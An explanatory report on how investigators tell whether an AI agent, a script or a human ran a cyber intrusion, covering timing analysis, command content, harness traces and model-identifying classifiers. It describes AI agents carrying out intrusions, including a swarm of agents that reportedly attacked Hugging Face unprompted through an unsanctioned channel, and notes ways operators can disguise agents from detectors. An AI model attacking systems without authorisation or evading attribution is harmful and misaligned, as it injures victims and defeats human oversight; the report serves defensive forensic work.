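# How to tell whether an AI or a human ran a cyber intrusion, from forensic and telemetry evidence

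## What investigators have to decide, and who can see what

A cyber intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system and everything the intruder does there. Investigators have always asked how the intruder got in, what they took and who they were. Since 2025 they have also had to ask how much of the intrusion a human directed and how much an AI system decided for itself. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put that question first among six that current detection methods are poorly equipped to answer.

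It became a practical question quickly. In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected a campaign against about thirty organisations in which AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. As late as February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out an attack from end to end in the real world. In July agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on no human's orders. And in November Google announced what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran at every stage with no human in the loop, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. (Given July, "first" has to mean the first by people who set out to attack someone.)

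### Why the answer could matter to a treaty

Whether an AI or a human ran the intrusion makes little difference to the affected organisation at first. Netwrix's *System logs* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, points out that the exposure is the same whether a person, a script or an agent issued the commands, and that the first job is still to find out what changed.

Governments have more reason to care whether an AI ran an attack, because the answer could trigger a halt agreement, in which states agree to stop some frontier AI training when a stated condition is met. The condition could be an attack of the kind described in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international meetings of AI scientists, which says that no AI system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.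 Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact under which specified steps in AI development slow or pause once agreed warning signs appear, and one of her signs is sharp movement towards dangerous cyber capability. Some draft agreements don't require anyone to decide whether an AI ran an attack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, caps the amount of computation used in training and checks the cap by tracking AI chips.

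When an attack can trigger a halt in training, investigators have to decide whether an AI carried it out autonomously. Suppose an intrusion knocks out a payment network. If a criminal gang chose the target and directed a model to carry out the attack, this is a crime, and the police have a gang to look for. If an AI agent attacked without being told to, a developer has lost control of a system, which is the situation the halt is meant for. The damage is the same in both cases. A false positive (a case wrongly classed as AI-driven) would stop training because of something humans did, while a false negative would let training continue even though a developer had lost control of a system.

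States may also disagree about what "meaningful human control" means. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution that a country under attack might struggle to tell whether an autonomous system's action was accidental or ordered by its rival. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition of the phrase, because otherwise each could use it to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. The United States wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks with China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters story from September 2026.

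### What happens in an intrusion

Most intrusions pass through the same few stages. The intruder first looks for targets by finding out which machines respond, what software they run and where that software has flaws. The intruder then gets in through one of those flaws or with a stolen password, spreads from the first machine to others, often by collecting more passwords and trying them elsewhere, and takes data out. Professionals use more detailed breakdowns. The most common, according to Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, is ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics.

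MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, lists the September 2025 campaign under GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the group behind it. The attackers used AI at every stage. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to scan the targets' address ranges, write and deploy a custom exploit against a flaw in a public-facing application, test harvested passwords on other machines, and extract proprietary information from internal databases. Before the attackers exfiltrated the data, Claude Code wrote a summary of it, which a human reviewed and approved.

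That campaign involved most of the components that investigators now have to consider. The model is the language model itself, which takes in and produces text and cannot act on another computer unaided. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a control loop. When the model's output contains a request for a command or a service, known as a tool call, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model. An AI agent is a model that works in this loop, choosing an action, running it through tools and reading the result before choosing again. The operator is the human who launches, directs or supervises the intrusion. An intervention is any point during the operation at which a human gives an instruction, an approval or a correction. Scripted automation, which predates AI agents, is software that follows fixed rules at machine speed, with no language model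 choosing the steps.

### Who or what might be driving

Behind a given series of hostile commands there could be:

- A human typing them.
- A human running scripts. Tools such as Nmap, which scans networks, do the fast and repetitive part, and the human picks the tool and reads the output.
- A human carrying out an AI's suggestions. The model proposes the next step or writes the code, and the person decides whether to use it.
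- An agent with human approvals. It runs the steps itself but waits for a person at certain points, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.
- An agent that an operator launches and leaves alone. ITPro describes a thief who used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written playbooks to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.
- An agent that attacks though nobody asked it to. The Hugging Face intrusion is the known case, with 17,600 recorded actions and nobody directing them, by the count of the network company Akamai.

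Real operations don't fit neatly into these categories. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator running twelve agents against organisations in 11 countries, and someone doing that can hardly follow each agent closely, whatever approvals the harness requires. Control can also shift between human and AI during an operation, for instance if a human picks the victim, leaves an agent to break in and returns for the data. It is therefore safer to estimate who was in control at each stage than to give the whole operation one label.

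Telling a human from a machine is often easy, because no one types forty commands a second. Telling an AI agent from a script is harder, and is often the first question that takes real work. A Netwrix post lists the usual signs of an agent: it moves fast, retries a failed command almost at once with corrected syntax, takes few unnecessary steps and generates many log entries. The post adds that a well-written script could produce every one of these signs.

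A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. A burst of commands at machine speed is far more probable from software than from a person typing, so it is strong evidence of software. But the ratio is close to one when the comparison is between a script and an AI agent, so the burst barely helps investigators tell those two apart.

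Adaptation would separate those two. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks, whereas an autonomous system adjusts to situations its designers never programmed. Michael Clarke of the security firm Sysdig made a similar argument about an intrusion that went from entry to a copied database within an hour. The command log contained a planning note in Chinese, roughly "let's see what else we can do next", and Clarke told Digital Today that prebuilt scripts contain no such internal monologue. The note is decent evidence against an ordinary script, but weaker evidence against a script whose author wanted to be taken for an agent.

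### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Investigators have to decide whether AI was used, whether it chose the steps, and whether a human directed the operation. Headline writers conflate these questions, but answering one settles less about the others than it seems to.

An intrusion can involve AI without the AI making any decisions. Otto writes that until November, Google's trackers mostly saw attackers use AI to speed up work that people still directed, such as composing phishing lures, writing code and summarising stolen data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention malware called PROMPTFLUX that has Google's Gemini model rewrite its source code every hour. The rewriting disguises the malware but doesn't plan the attack. The absence of a human operator doesn't imply AI either. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, runs the same steps on each one with no AI model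 involved and no person directing it.

In GTG-1002, the second and third questions have different answers. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures how much of the work the agents did, not who was in charge. Humans chose the targets and decided whether to take the data. Under Mayoral-Vilches's strict rule, anyone who can veto the system at any point is part of the loop, even if the review happens later, so the campaign was human-directed.

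The rule helps less when an operator starts an agent and leaves it to run, as in Google's November case. The system, which Google's researchers named exploit_agent, compares widely used software before and after a security fix, infers the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. But the code included a configuration file that showed its user where to enter API keys, the credentials that give a program access to an online service such as a hosted model. Someone filled in that file, so "no human in the loop" describes the run but not the set-up. An engineer would correctly call the attack autonomous, and a prosecutor would correctly say that somebody ordered it. A halt agreement would have to specify which sense applies. Investigators can at least report separately whether a human set the goal, whether a human picked the victims, and how often a human intervened after the start.

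Investigators can also confuse capability with autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, and capability as how well it performs on tests. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without help, though only against small and weakly defended networks. Such a result makes it credible that the operator of a real intrusion left the work to an AI, but it doesn't show that the operator did so in any particular case.

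### Where the evidence sits

Investigators work from telemetry, the timestamped records that systems keep of activity such as requests, commands and logins. The records of a single intrusion are usually spread across four places with different owners.

| Vantage point | What it normally records | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Logins, commands, connections and changed files, with times | Prompts, reasoning, anything the operator did elsewhere |
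| Intermediary hosts (rented or hijacked machines between operator and victim) | Traffic in both directions, tools and code left behind, stolen data in transit | The operator's identity; often the prompts |
| Model provider | Prompts, replies, tool calls, returned results, account details | Steps run on other companies' models or with no model at all |
| Operator's own machine | The harness, its instructions, the agent log, human approvals | Little, if it is intact; investigators seldom get it |

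Investigators nearly always start with victim-side evidence, which is what the attacked organisation can see on its own systems and network. This evidence is plentiful but hard to interpret. Bridges and colleagues note that single log entries often carry too little information, and that piecing them together is slow and requires knowledge of the particular network. The security company Sophos also found that legitimate coding assistants, which try alternatives when a command fails, resemble an attacker at the keyboard. Investigators could sometimes identify an agent by tracing which program started which on the affected machine, but Netwrix warns that the agent's harness may be running remotely, where the victim can't see it.

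Intermediary hosts can be more revealing, because intruders keep their tools there. Google drew on evidence from an attackers' staging server, a machine for holding tools and stolen data. The victim data on it pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. In the six-hour credential theft, the attacker hosted the whole multi-agent system on another organisation's compromised cloud infrastructure. In such a case, a third party unaware of the intrusion may hold the best evidence.

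The model's provider can hold an agent log, which records an agent's prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. This log is the most direct evidence of who chose the steps. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 in detail because the attackers ran their agents through its service. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as attackers spread their work over several models. A campaign against the Mexican government combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so each company has only part of the conversation and may have no reason to find it suspicious. If attackers use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, no provider monitors its use. The only complete log may then be on the operator's machine or another host used to run the agent.

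The choice of records matters a great deal because human interventions leave so little evidence on the victim's network. When the human operator in the GTG-1002 campaign read Claude Code's summary and approved the removal of the data, Anthropic could see the exchange. On the victim's network, it would have produced no command or login, and at most a pause in the intruder's activity.

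## Reading speed, pauses and session length

Timing is the first evidence most investigators have, because an organisation usually knows when each login, request and command arrived, even if it never sees a prompt or an agent log.

### Building the timeline

Investigators start by copying the records from every affected system. They convert the timestamps to one time zone (normally UTC), merge the records into a single list and mark the entries that belong to the intruder. Difficult cases can take weeks because there may be hundreds of millions of records in hundreds of formats, according to *Autonomous timeline analysis and threat hunting*, a talk on automating the work.

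Hugging Face's investigators had more evidence than most victims, who have only their own platform logs. While fighting off the intrusion, they recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents were using as a base. They extracted the commands and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

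Two machines' clocks rarely agree to the second, and a 20-second difference can make a slow reaction look instant or an effect appear to come before its cause. If the difference is constant, investigators can find an event that both machines recorded, such as a login, and shift one log to match the other. If a clock drifts, they need several such events. Some software also saves log entries in batches, so a run of identical times may only show when the batch was written. It is safest to measure gaps between entries in the same log, because a constant clock error cancels out.

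Investigators also have to decide what counts as one action. A person can type a single command that sends a thousand requests. If each request counts as an action, the activity will seem to run at machine speed, even though a person could easily have typed the command.

### What the Hugging Face average hides

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July 2026 and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Over just under 108 hours, that averages one action every 22 seconds. An administrator repairing a server might type at that rate for an hour, so the average alone gives little reason to suspect a machine.

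*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) counts 1,135 actions on 10 July, or one every 76 seconds, and 7,677 on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. Averaging over a whole day hides faster bursts, so even the higher rate is one a busy person could reach. The rate also depends on what is counted. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) groups the actions into about 6,280 clusters, or only about one a minute.

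The average also depends on how many sessions are active at once. One worker taking a step every 22 seconds for four and a half days would produce this average, and so would ten agents that each work at that pace but only a tenth of the time. Far more agents were involved at Hugging Face. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, which found about 1,200 agents, in separate sandboxes (isolated test environments), using an unsanctioned channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Dividing the recovered actions evenly gives each of the 700 about 25, or one every four hours. No agent worked at that pace, because the agents came and went in what Hugging Face's *Security incident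 disclosure* (2026) calls a swarm of short-lived sandboxes.

Investigators have to split the timeline into sessions before they compute a rate. They can separate sessions by login, source address or running process, measure each one only while it is active, and count how many overlap.

### What each measure should look like

In theory the three kinds of intruder should differ on most measures:

| Measure | Human typing | Script | AI agent |
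|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | Low over a full day | Whatever its author set | Depends mostly on how many agents run |
| Peak rate | A command every few seconds, unless pasted | Very high | Very high within one tool call, lower between calls |
| Gaps between commands | Irregular, seconds to minutes | Short and even, or set by a timer | Bursts separated by irregular pauses |
| Overlapping sessions | Few, with attention on one at a time | Many, usually repeating the same steps | Many, possibly doing different work |
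| Delay from a result to the action that depends on it | Long enough to read and type | Very short, whatever the result | Usually seconds, longer for harder results |
| Nights and weekends | One person has to sleep | Continuous or on a schedule | Continuous until the task, budget or access runs out |
| Resumption after a break | Often some rechecking | From the start or a fixed checkpoint | From saved notes, or with early steps repeated |

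The timing differs because of how and when decisions are made. A person reads the output, decides and types, and can attend properly to only one screen at a time. A script's author made the decisions in advance, so the script waits only for the network and the target. An AI agent has to call the model for each decision, which causes a pause every time, but once a tool call starts, the code inside it runs as fast as any script.

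*Fingerprinting AI Attacks* (Ballmer, 2026), a blog post from the security vendor LimaCharlie, describes the resulting rhythm as "fast but not metronomic". This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the post gives no measurements to support it.

### The delay after a result

A gap of 50 milliseconds between two commands rules out typing, but the commands could have come from a script or from an agent that put both in one tool call. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, therefore asks whether the commands in the intrusion with the Chinese planning note were written beforehand or composed during the session.

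The delay between a result and the next action that depends on it bears on that question more directly. To measure it, investigators pick a result the intruder couldn't have predicted, such as an error message or a newly found password, and find the first later command that uses it. They measure from when the result came back, because measuring from the command's launch would count its running time as thinking time. They repeat this for as many results as they can and check whether the delay was longer for harder results.

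A script reacts to easy and hard results equally fast. A person slows down for hard ones, but needs a few seconds to read even an easy one. An agent also slows down, because a language model writes its output one token (a small piece of text) at a time, so more reasoning and longer code take more time. At 80 tokens a second, for example, 240 tokens of code take three seconds to write, and 1,600 tokens of reasoning beforehand add another 20. Delays that grow with difficulty are evidence against a script, and delays too short for reading and typing are evidence against a person. When both appear together, an agent is the natural explanation.

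*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the best published example, an extortion attack on a database. The intruder created an administrator account and 12 seconds later failed to log in with it. Twelve seconds later, it tested two possible causes at once. Nineteen seconds later, it sent a 15-line fix that deleted the account, prepared the password by a different method and recreated the account. The login worked 11 seconds later.

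The longest of the four gaps came before the step that needed the most code, as one would expect from an agent but not from a fixed retry routine. If the 15 lines averaged 40 characters, a person would have had to type about 230 words a minute, without stopping to think, to produce them in the 31 seconds after the failed login. A person pasting in a chatbot's answers is harder to rule out, though they would have had to be very quick. Four gaps are a tiny sample, but Clark counts more than 600 payloads, so anyone with the full capture could plot delay against difficulty across the whole attack. That would be much stronger evidence than one episode.

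Timings in published accounts need checking before they are used as evidence. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark describes commands arriving at a "sub-second" pace and also one block of commands every ten seconds. The five commands with printed times are between 8 and 22 seconds apart, slow enough for a person pasting prepared text. He says the stolen cloud credentials were first used four minutes after the theft, but his timestamps put the gap at 62 minutes. (Four minutes is the gap between that first use and the login to the next machine.) The chain that he says ran in "under one hour" took 69 minutes. These discrepancies weaken the timing evidence, but his case for an AI rests mainly on what the commands contained.

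### Has anyone tested the agent rhythm?

The direct tests come from web browsing, where researchers can easily record agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) expected agents to follow a cycle of pausing, thinking and acting, with gaps of under a second between actions in a burst and longer gaps while the model worked. They recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude operating a browser and compared them with human sessions and simulated bots.

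Their detector found every agent, and it could do so without the pauses, using only how often the mouse produced events and how often a click came without the pointer first moving to the spot. Both measures reflect Playwright, the software that operated the browser, so an ordinary script using Playwright would presumably show the same patterns. Because the bots were simulated, the experiment can't show whether timing separates a real script from a real agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) still calls it unclear whether agents behave in a way that distinguishes them from both humans and traditional bots.

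Choudhary and colleagues also trained four detectors with only two labels, human and bot. Three of them classified between 30 and 39 per cent of the agents as human. An investigator who considers only whether a person or a script ran the intrusion could make the same mistake.

Pauses are more useful once it is clear that the intruder is an agent. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, ran 14 models through the same browsing harness and trained a classifier to name the model from its actions. Timing was the strongest clue, and the best score was 96 per cent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A classifier trained on one harness was almost no better than chance on another.

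The harness matters this much because it determines how often the model is called. Of the six web agents compared in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), AutoGen had the longest gaps between events, probably because it calls the model before every action. A harness may also cut off commands after a fixed time or run several tool calls at once, and Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues show in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) that both behaviours are visible in the requests a target receives. Agents probably don't share a single rhythm, so to recognise an agent by its timing, investigators would need recordings of the likely model in the likely harness, on a similar task.

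### How fast human-run intrusions already are

An intrusion's speed has to be judged against what people achieve with ordinary tools. The usual measure is breakout time, the time between an intruder's entry and the first move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the 2025 average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes and a fastest time of 4 minutes.

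Both companies sell defences against fast attackers, and neither provides a sample of intrusions run only by humans. CrowdStrike presents its figures under a headline about AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026), ReliaQuest attributes the speed to automation and AI, and says that 80 per cent of ransomware groups use one or both. That figure combines the two things an investigator wants to separate.

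Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) is a better comparison class. It covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Sophos' responders saw one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in that year, a deepfake video that never led to a full investigation, though some undetected use is likely. The median intruder tried to reach Active Directory, the system that controls accounts on a Windows network, after 3.4 hours, 70 per cent faster than the year before. The median intrusion was discovered after three days.

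Criminals who break in often pass their access to a second group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time for this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Such a fast handoff doesn't necessarily indicate AI. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group now installing the second group's tools during the break-in, so everything is ready when the second group connects. He doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

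The known agent cases aren't exceptionally fast compared with these figures. The intruder in *AI agent at the wheel* took 67 minutes to log in to a second machine, more than twice CrowdStrike's average, largely because of a 48-minute pause. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (Hatagale, 2026) reports that the agents at Hugging Face took about 13 hours to get from one foothold to control of several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They then gained control of two clusters within one second of each other, using a single stolen credential, but a short script could have done that too. The time an intruder takes to reach a milestone depends mostly on how well defended the target was and how much the intruder had prepared.

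The 2025 figures may also be the last large set in which nearly all the intruders were human. As more criminals use AI agents, later averages will mix human and AI intrusions, and investigators will lose the human baseline unless responders record which kind each case was.

### Activity that never stops

One person can't work for four days without sleep, so if commands that need new decisions keep arriving around the clock for that long, one person can't have typed them all. The Hugging Face intrusion ran from a Thursday to a Monday, its busiest day was a Saturday, and the last recorded action came after the security team had cut network access.

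Even here the daily totals don't prove that activity was continuous. The 7,677 actions on the Saturday would fit into 16 hours at one every 7.5 seconds, leaving eight hours for sleep. Investigators need hourly counts, and they should look for a quiet period that recurs at about the same time each day, whatever the time zone.

If there is no such period, a human team could still be working in shifts. Three people on eight-hour shifts can cover a full day, and their handovers may show up as short lulls or changes in habits. The agents at Hugging Face also worked in something like shifts, since hundreds of them took part from short-lived sandboxes. The four and a half days of activity are therefore weak evidence of how long any one agent kept going.

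Scheduled jobs can also add log entries when neither a human nor an AI is active. In the JADEPUFFER case, the intruder scheduled a task on the first machine to contact an outside server every 30 minutes. Such entries are easy to recognise by their even spacing, and investigators should remove them before judging whether the remaining activity is continuous.

A session can look longer than the work done in it because a stolen login token can stay valid long after the theft. In one phishing case Sophos describes, the attacker was still using a session that the victim had approved nearly a week earlier. The default lifetime for that kind of token is 90 days. The time from login to logout is therefore a poor measure of activity, and investigators should instead count the time when the intruder was active.

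Saved notes and checkpoints also make it harder to tell an AI from a human by how an intrusion resumes after a pause. An agent that has lost its earlier context may explore the same machine again, and a person may recheck a few things before going on. But an agent or person with good notes, or a script with a checkpoint, can continue from the exact step where the work stopped. The pause itself could be a human deciding what to do next or an agent waiting its turn.

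Night and weekend work is weak evidence of an AI agent. Sophos found that criminals launched 88 per cent of ransomware outside business hours, in the victim's local time. If business hours are 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday, about 70 per cent of the week falls outside them, so an agent that ignored the clock would launch about 70 per cent of its attacks then. The likelihood ratio for agent over human is 70 to 88, or about 0.8, so a single ransomware attack outside business hours is, if anything, slightly more typical of a human.

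### Missing records and deliberate delay

An apparent pause may be a gap in the logs. Missing logs were among the most common problems in Sophos' cases, and some firewalls kept records for only seven days by default, or even 24 hours. Kutscher mentions intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in networks where logs are normally kept for 90. If ordinary users also disappear from the log during the pause, the records are probably missing.

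Rate limits cause pauses unrelated to thinking. A target may lock an account for some minutes after repeated failures, which stops all three kinds of intruder. A model provider may cap a customer's usage over a given period, which stops only the agent, but the victim can't see this cap. Pauses that last the same time whether the preceding result was easy or hard to interpret suggest a limit or a timer.

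An operator can also slow an agent down on purpose. When Lugoloobi and colleagues inserted random delays between actions, their classifier got much worse at identifying the model. It largely recovered after they retrained it on delayed recordings, because it learned to rely on the agents' actions instead of their timing. Retraining requires many labelled recordings with similar delays, which someone investigating a single intrusion is unlikely to have.

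Slow timing therefore rules out very little. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) contrasts a suspected agent, whose median response time was 1.7 seconds, with a session whose gaps often exceeded ten seconds. The slower session looked human but could have been a slow agent. Someone who wants a script to pass for an agent can also add irregular pauses. Making the pauses longer after harder results takes more work, because the script's author would have to predict which results will be harder.

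## Reading commands, code and mistakes left on the victim's systems

An operator can disguise an agent's timing by adding a few pauses, but its commands are harder to disguise because they still have to work on the victim's machine. Investigators find them in shell histories (records of the commands a machine ran), database logs, cloud audit logs and any scripts the intruder uploaded. They need to establish both whether a language model wrote a given step and whether a model decided to run it, but far more of the clues bear on the first question.

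### The Marimo intrusion

In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark makes the most detailed public argument based on content, analysing the intrusion with the Chinese planning note. On 10 May 2026 the intruder used a known flaw to enter an internet-facing Marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running Python code. They copied two cloud credentials and, about an hour later, used one to fetch a login key from the victim's cloud account. They then opened eight short sessions on an internal gateway machine. In 113 seconds, they used those sessions to survey the gateway, find a database password and copy out the database.

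The intruder asked that database for a list of its tables and, eight seconds later, began requesting six tables by name. Clark concludes that a model guessed the names from general knowledge, which a script tested in advance would not do. Nothing on the gateway showed which application the database belonged to, and the names resemble those in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, except that no Langflow release has a table called "credential". But anyone who read the list of tables would have known the names without guessing.

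The intruder may never have received the list. The request as Clark prints it has misplaced quotation marks, which should have made the database reject it. If the intruder made that mistake, the names were probably guesses, as Clark thinks, though a script's author could also include a stock list of tempting names. If Sysdig introduced the mistake when publishing the command, the intruder may have read the list and picked the promising entries, as a person could. The database's error log would show whether the request failed.

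Clark accepts that a human might write a planning note like the one in the command log. He rules out a human because the commands came from six addresses at a sub-second pace. His timestamps don't show that pace, and the addresses belonged to Cloudflare Workers, a service that can send each request from a different address, so one person could have used all six.

Clark also lists five habits that make output easier for software to read: separators between results, several queries in one call, a cap on the number of lines returned, no page breaks, and no error messages. A careful human script could contain any one of them, he says, but all five in one improvised session clearly point to AI. I would expect them to occur together, though, because they all help produce compact output to hand to something else, and a person who pastes results into a chatbot wants that too. Clark also says that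 every command discards error messages, but none of the three database commands he prints does so.

Clark's remaining argument is that the intruder used what they had just found. They took the database password from a file that the session had opened moments before, and chose a cloud secret from a list about 20 seconds old. Competent human intruders do this all the time, and Clark concedes that a script with enough parsing could do it.

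An agent is still the most likely explanation for those 113 seconds. The note and the capped output would have served little purpose in a fixed script, and a person relaying text to and from a chatbot would have had only eight seconds between the table request and the next command. The evidence of an agent in the hour before is much weaker, and the break-in followed a pattern Sysdig knew from earlier attacks on the same flaw.

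In *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, Clark also attributes a second intrusion through that flaw, on 29 May, to an agent. The intruder broke out of a container (an isolated environment for running software) and reached credentials for the system that manages containers. In his account of the first attack, Clark expects a prepared script to run commands in the same order, and even repeat the same typo, on every victim, and an agent to compose new commands for each. Anyone with the command logs from both intrusions could test this by comparing them. Differences would count against a script but not against a human, who would also vary the commands.

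### Comments and invented names

Sysdig classified an earlier case more cautiously. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on 28 November 2025 against a customer of Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Within eight minutes of stealing credentials, the intruder had replaced the code of an existing cloud function and used it to create keys for an administrator. Brucato and Clark infer that a language model wrote the code from its comments, its thorough error handling and how quickly it appeared.

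Comments are a reasonable clue that an AI wrote the code. Language models tend to explain the code they write, whereas a person writing a few dozen lines to run on a stolen account has no one to explain them to. But people also reuse code, and code from a tutorial or shared toolkit comes with its comments and error handling already in place. The intruder uploaded three versions, and the last named one of the victim's administrators, so someone or something edited it during the attack. If the code was reused, the speed of that edit adds little evidence of an AI, because a person can change a name in seconds.

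The comments were in Serbian, which Brucato and Clark take as a hint of the intruder's origin. The language may also be a sign that a Serbian-speaking human was instructing a chatbot, since chatbots usually answer in the language of the question.

Invented details are better evidence that a model wrote something. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible names for things that don't exist. One of the intruder's scripts tried to download training code from a nonexistent GitHub page, supposedly Anthropic's. It is hard to see why a person would make up that address.

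The account numbers are weaker evidence. The intruder tried to enter accounts numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321, and Brucato and Clark regard such numbers as typical of hallucination. But the first is the standard example in Amazon's documentation, so a person who pasted sample code without editing it would leave the same trace. The intruder also chose the name "claude-session" for one session. They were using the victim's account to run Claude models, so the name may describe their goal.

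These clues concern who wrote the code, and Sysdig's label "AI-assisted" fits them. Clark later called the Marimo intrusion the first agent-driven one his team had captured.

Malware can contain signs of AI even when no AI directs it. Vectra AI, a security vendor, described a malware wave that compromised more than 400 software packages. The malware looked for credentials to AI services, had a component that ran whenever a developer opened a new Claude session, and published changes under an author name that included "claude". But fixed code controlled how it spread, and no model chose any of its actions.

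### Repairs and harness defaults

A repair that fits the error is better evidence of who or what was making the decisions than a comment is, because whoever made the repair must have read the error. A script can recover only by trying alternatives its author prepared, so investigators should check whether the change addresses the particular error. Trying the next password on a list is a routine response to any failure, whereas the JADEPUFFER intruder's fix for the failed login dealt with that particular failure. The content of the fix is therefore evidence against a script, but a skilled person could have made the same repair, so only its speed is evidence against a human operator.

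The harness can also leave traces. Pasquini and colleagues read the source code of about twenty harnesses to find their default settings. Two that they tested, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, hide most of the characters in certain passwords and tokens before the model sees them. If an intruder then tries to log in with the shortened version, a harness of this kind was probably in use, although a person could also have copied the password from a log that had already shortened it. An intruder who uses the full password could be a human or an AI, since Claude Code left all three kinds of credential in the test intact.

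### The Spanish case

People can publicly attribute a breach to an AI before the evidence supports it. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, received its first notification of a breach by an AI agent, which modified personal data and accessed invoices. According to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026), the agent allegedly logged in, discovered a vulnerability and reached the personal data.

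Human intruders take the same steps in the same order as AI agents, so the sequence is about equally likely from either. To justify calling the intruder an agent, an investigator would need to know how each step led to the next, such as whether the intruder wrote new commands in response to what the victim's system returned.

The wording became more definite within two days. On 15 September LaPresse's *Spagna, rilevato primo possibile attacco da parte di un agente AI autonomo* (2026) called it a possible attack by an agent. On the 16th Townsend still wrote "allegedly" and described an investigation in progress. By the 17th Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, said the agency had reported a breach that an autonomous agent carried out. Under EU law an organisation that suffers a breach has to notify the regulator, so the label presumably came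 from the victim or its advisers, and the regulator would not yet have tested it when logging the notification.

### Recognising a particular model

*Trace* (2026), by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, describes a classifier that identifies the model family behind an attacking agent from the shell commands it runs on a decoy machine. The classifier was right in 98 per cent of sessions. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the test covered only seven models, one from each family, in a single scenario resembling a hacking competition, and that the training and test sessions came from the same set-up. The classifier may therefore have learned little more than how each model approaches that one exercise.

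The 98 per cent is a closed-set accuracy, which means that the classifier chooses from a fixed list of seven models and the testers give it only sessions from those models. It cannot answer "none of these", so it would attribute a human's session to one of the seven.

Suppose an investigator ran such a classifier on 100 intrusions, 40 of them by the seven models and 60 by people, scripts or other models. The classifier would attribute each intrusion to one of the seven models, and about 39 of the 100 attributions would be correct. If the investigator treated every attribution as a sign of AI, every human intrusion would be a false positive.

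Lugoloobi and colleagues left each of their 14 browsing agents out of the classifier's training data in turn, then scored how well the classifier separated that agent's sessions from those of the agents it was trained on. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Most agents scored above 0.6, and the best score was 0.84. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest agent to identify when it was in the training data. When it was left out, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four tasks, so the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more likely to come from a known agent than sessions that actually did.

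Even known models are hard to identify from short sessions. Averaged over the four tasks, the classifier scored 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.72 after a hundred, while guessing would score about 0.07. The final phase of the Marimo intrusion consisted of only eight blocks of commands, which may be too few to identify a model, although clicks and shell commands aren't directly comparable.

An operator's instructions also change how an agent behaves. When Lugoloobi and colleagues told the agents to follow a set browsing procedure, the classifier's score on one shopping task fell from 0.92 to 0.44, and it recovered only after they retrained the classifier on sessions with the new instructions. Attackers who give their agents written playbooks may unintentionally make a classifier less reliable in the same way.

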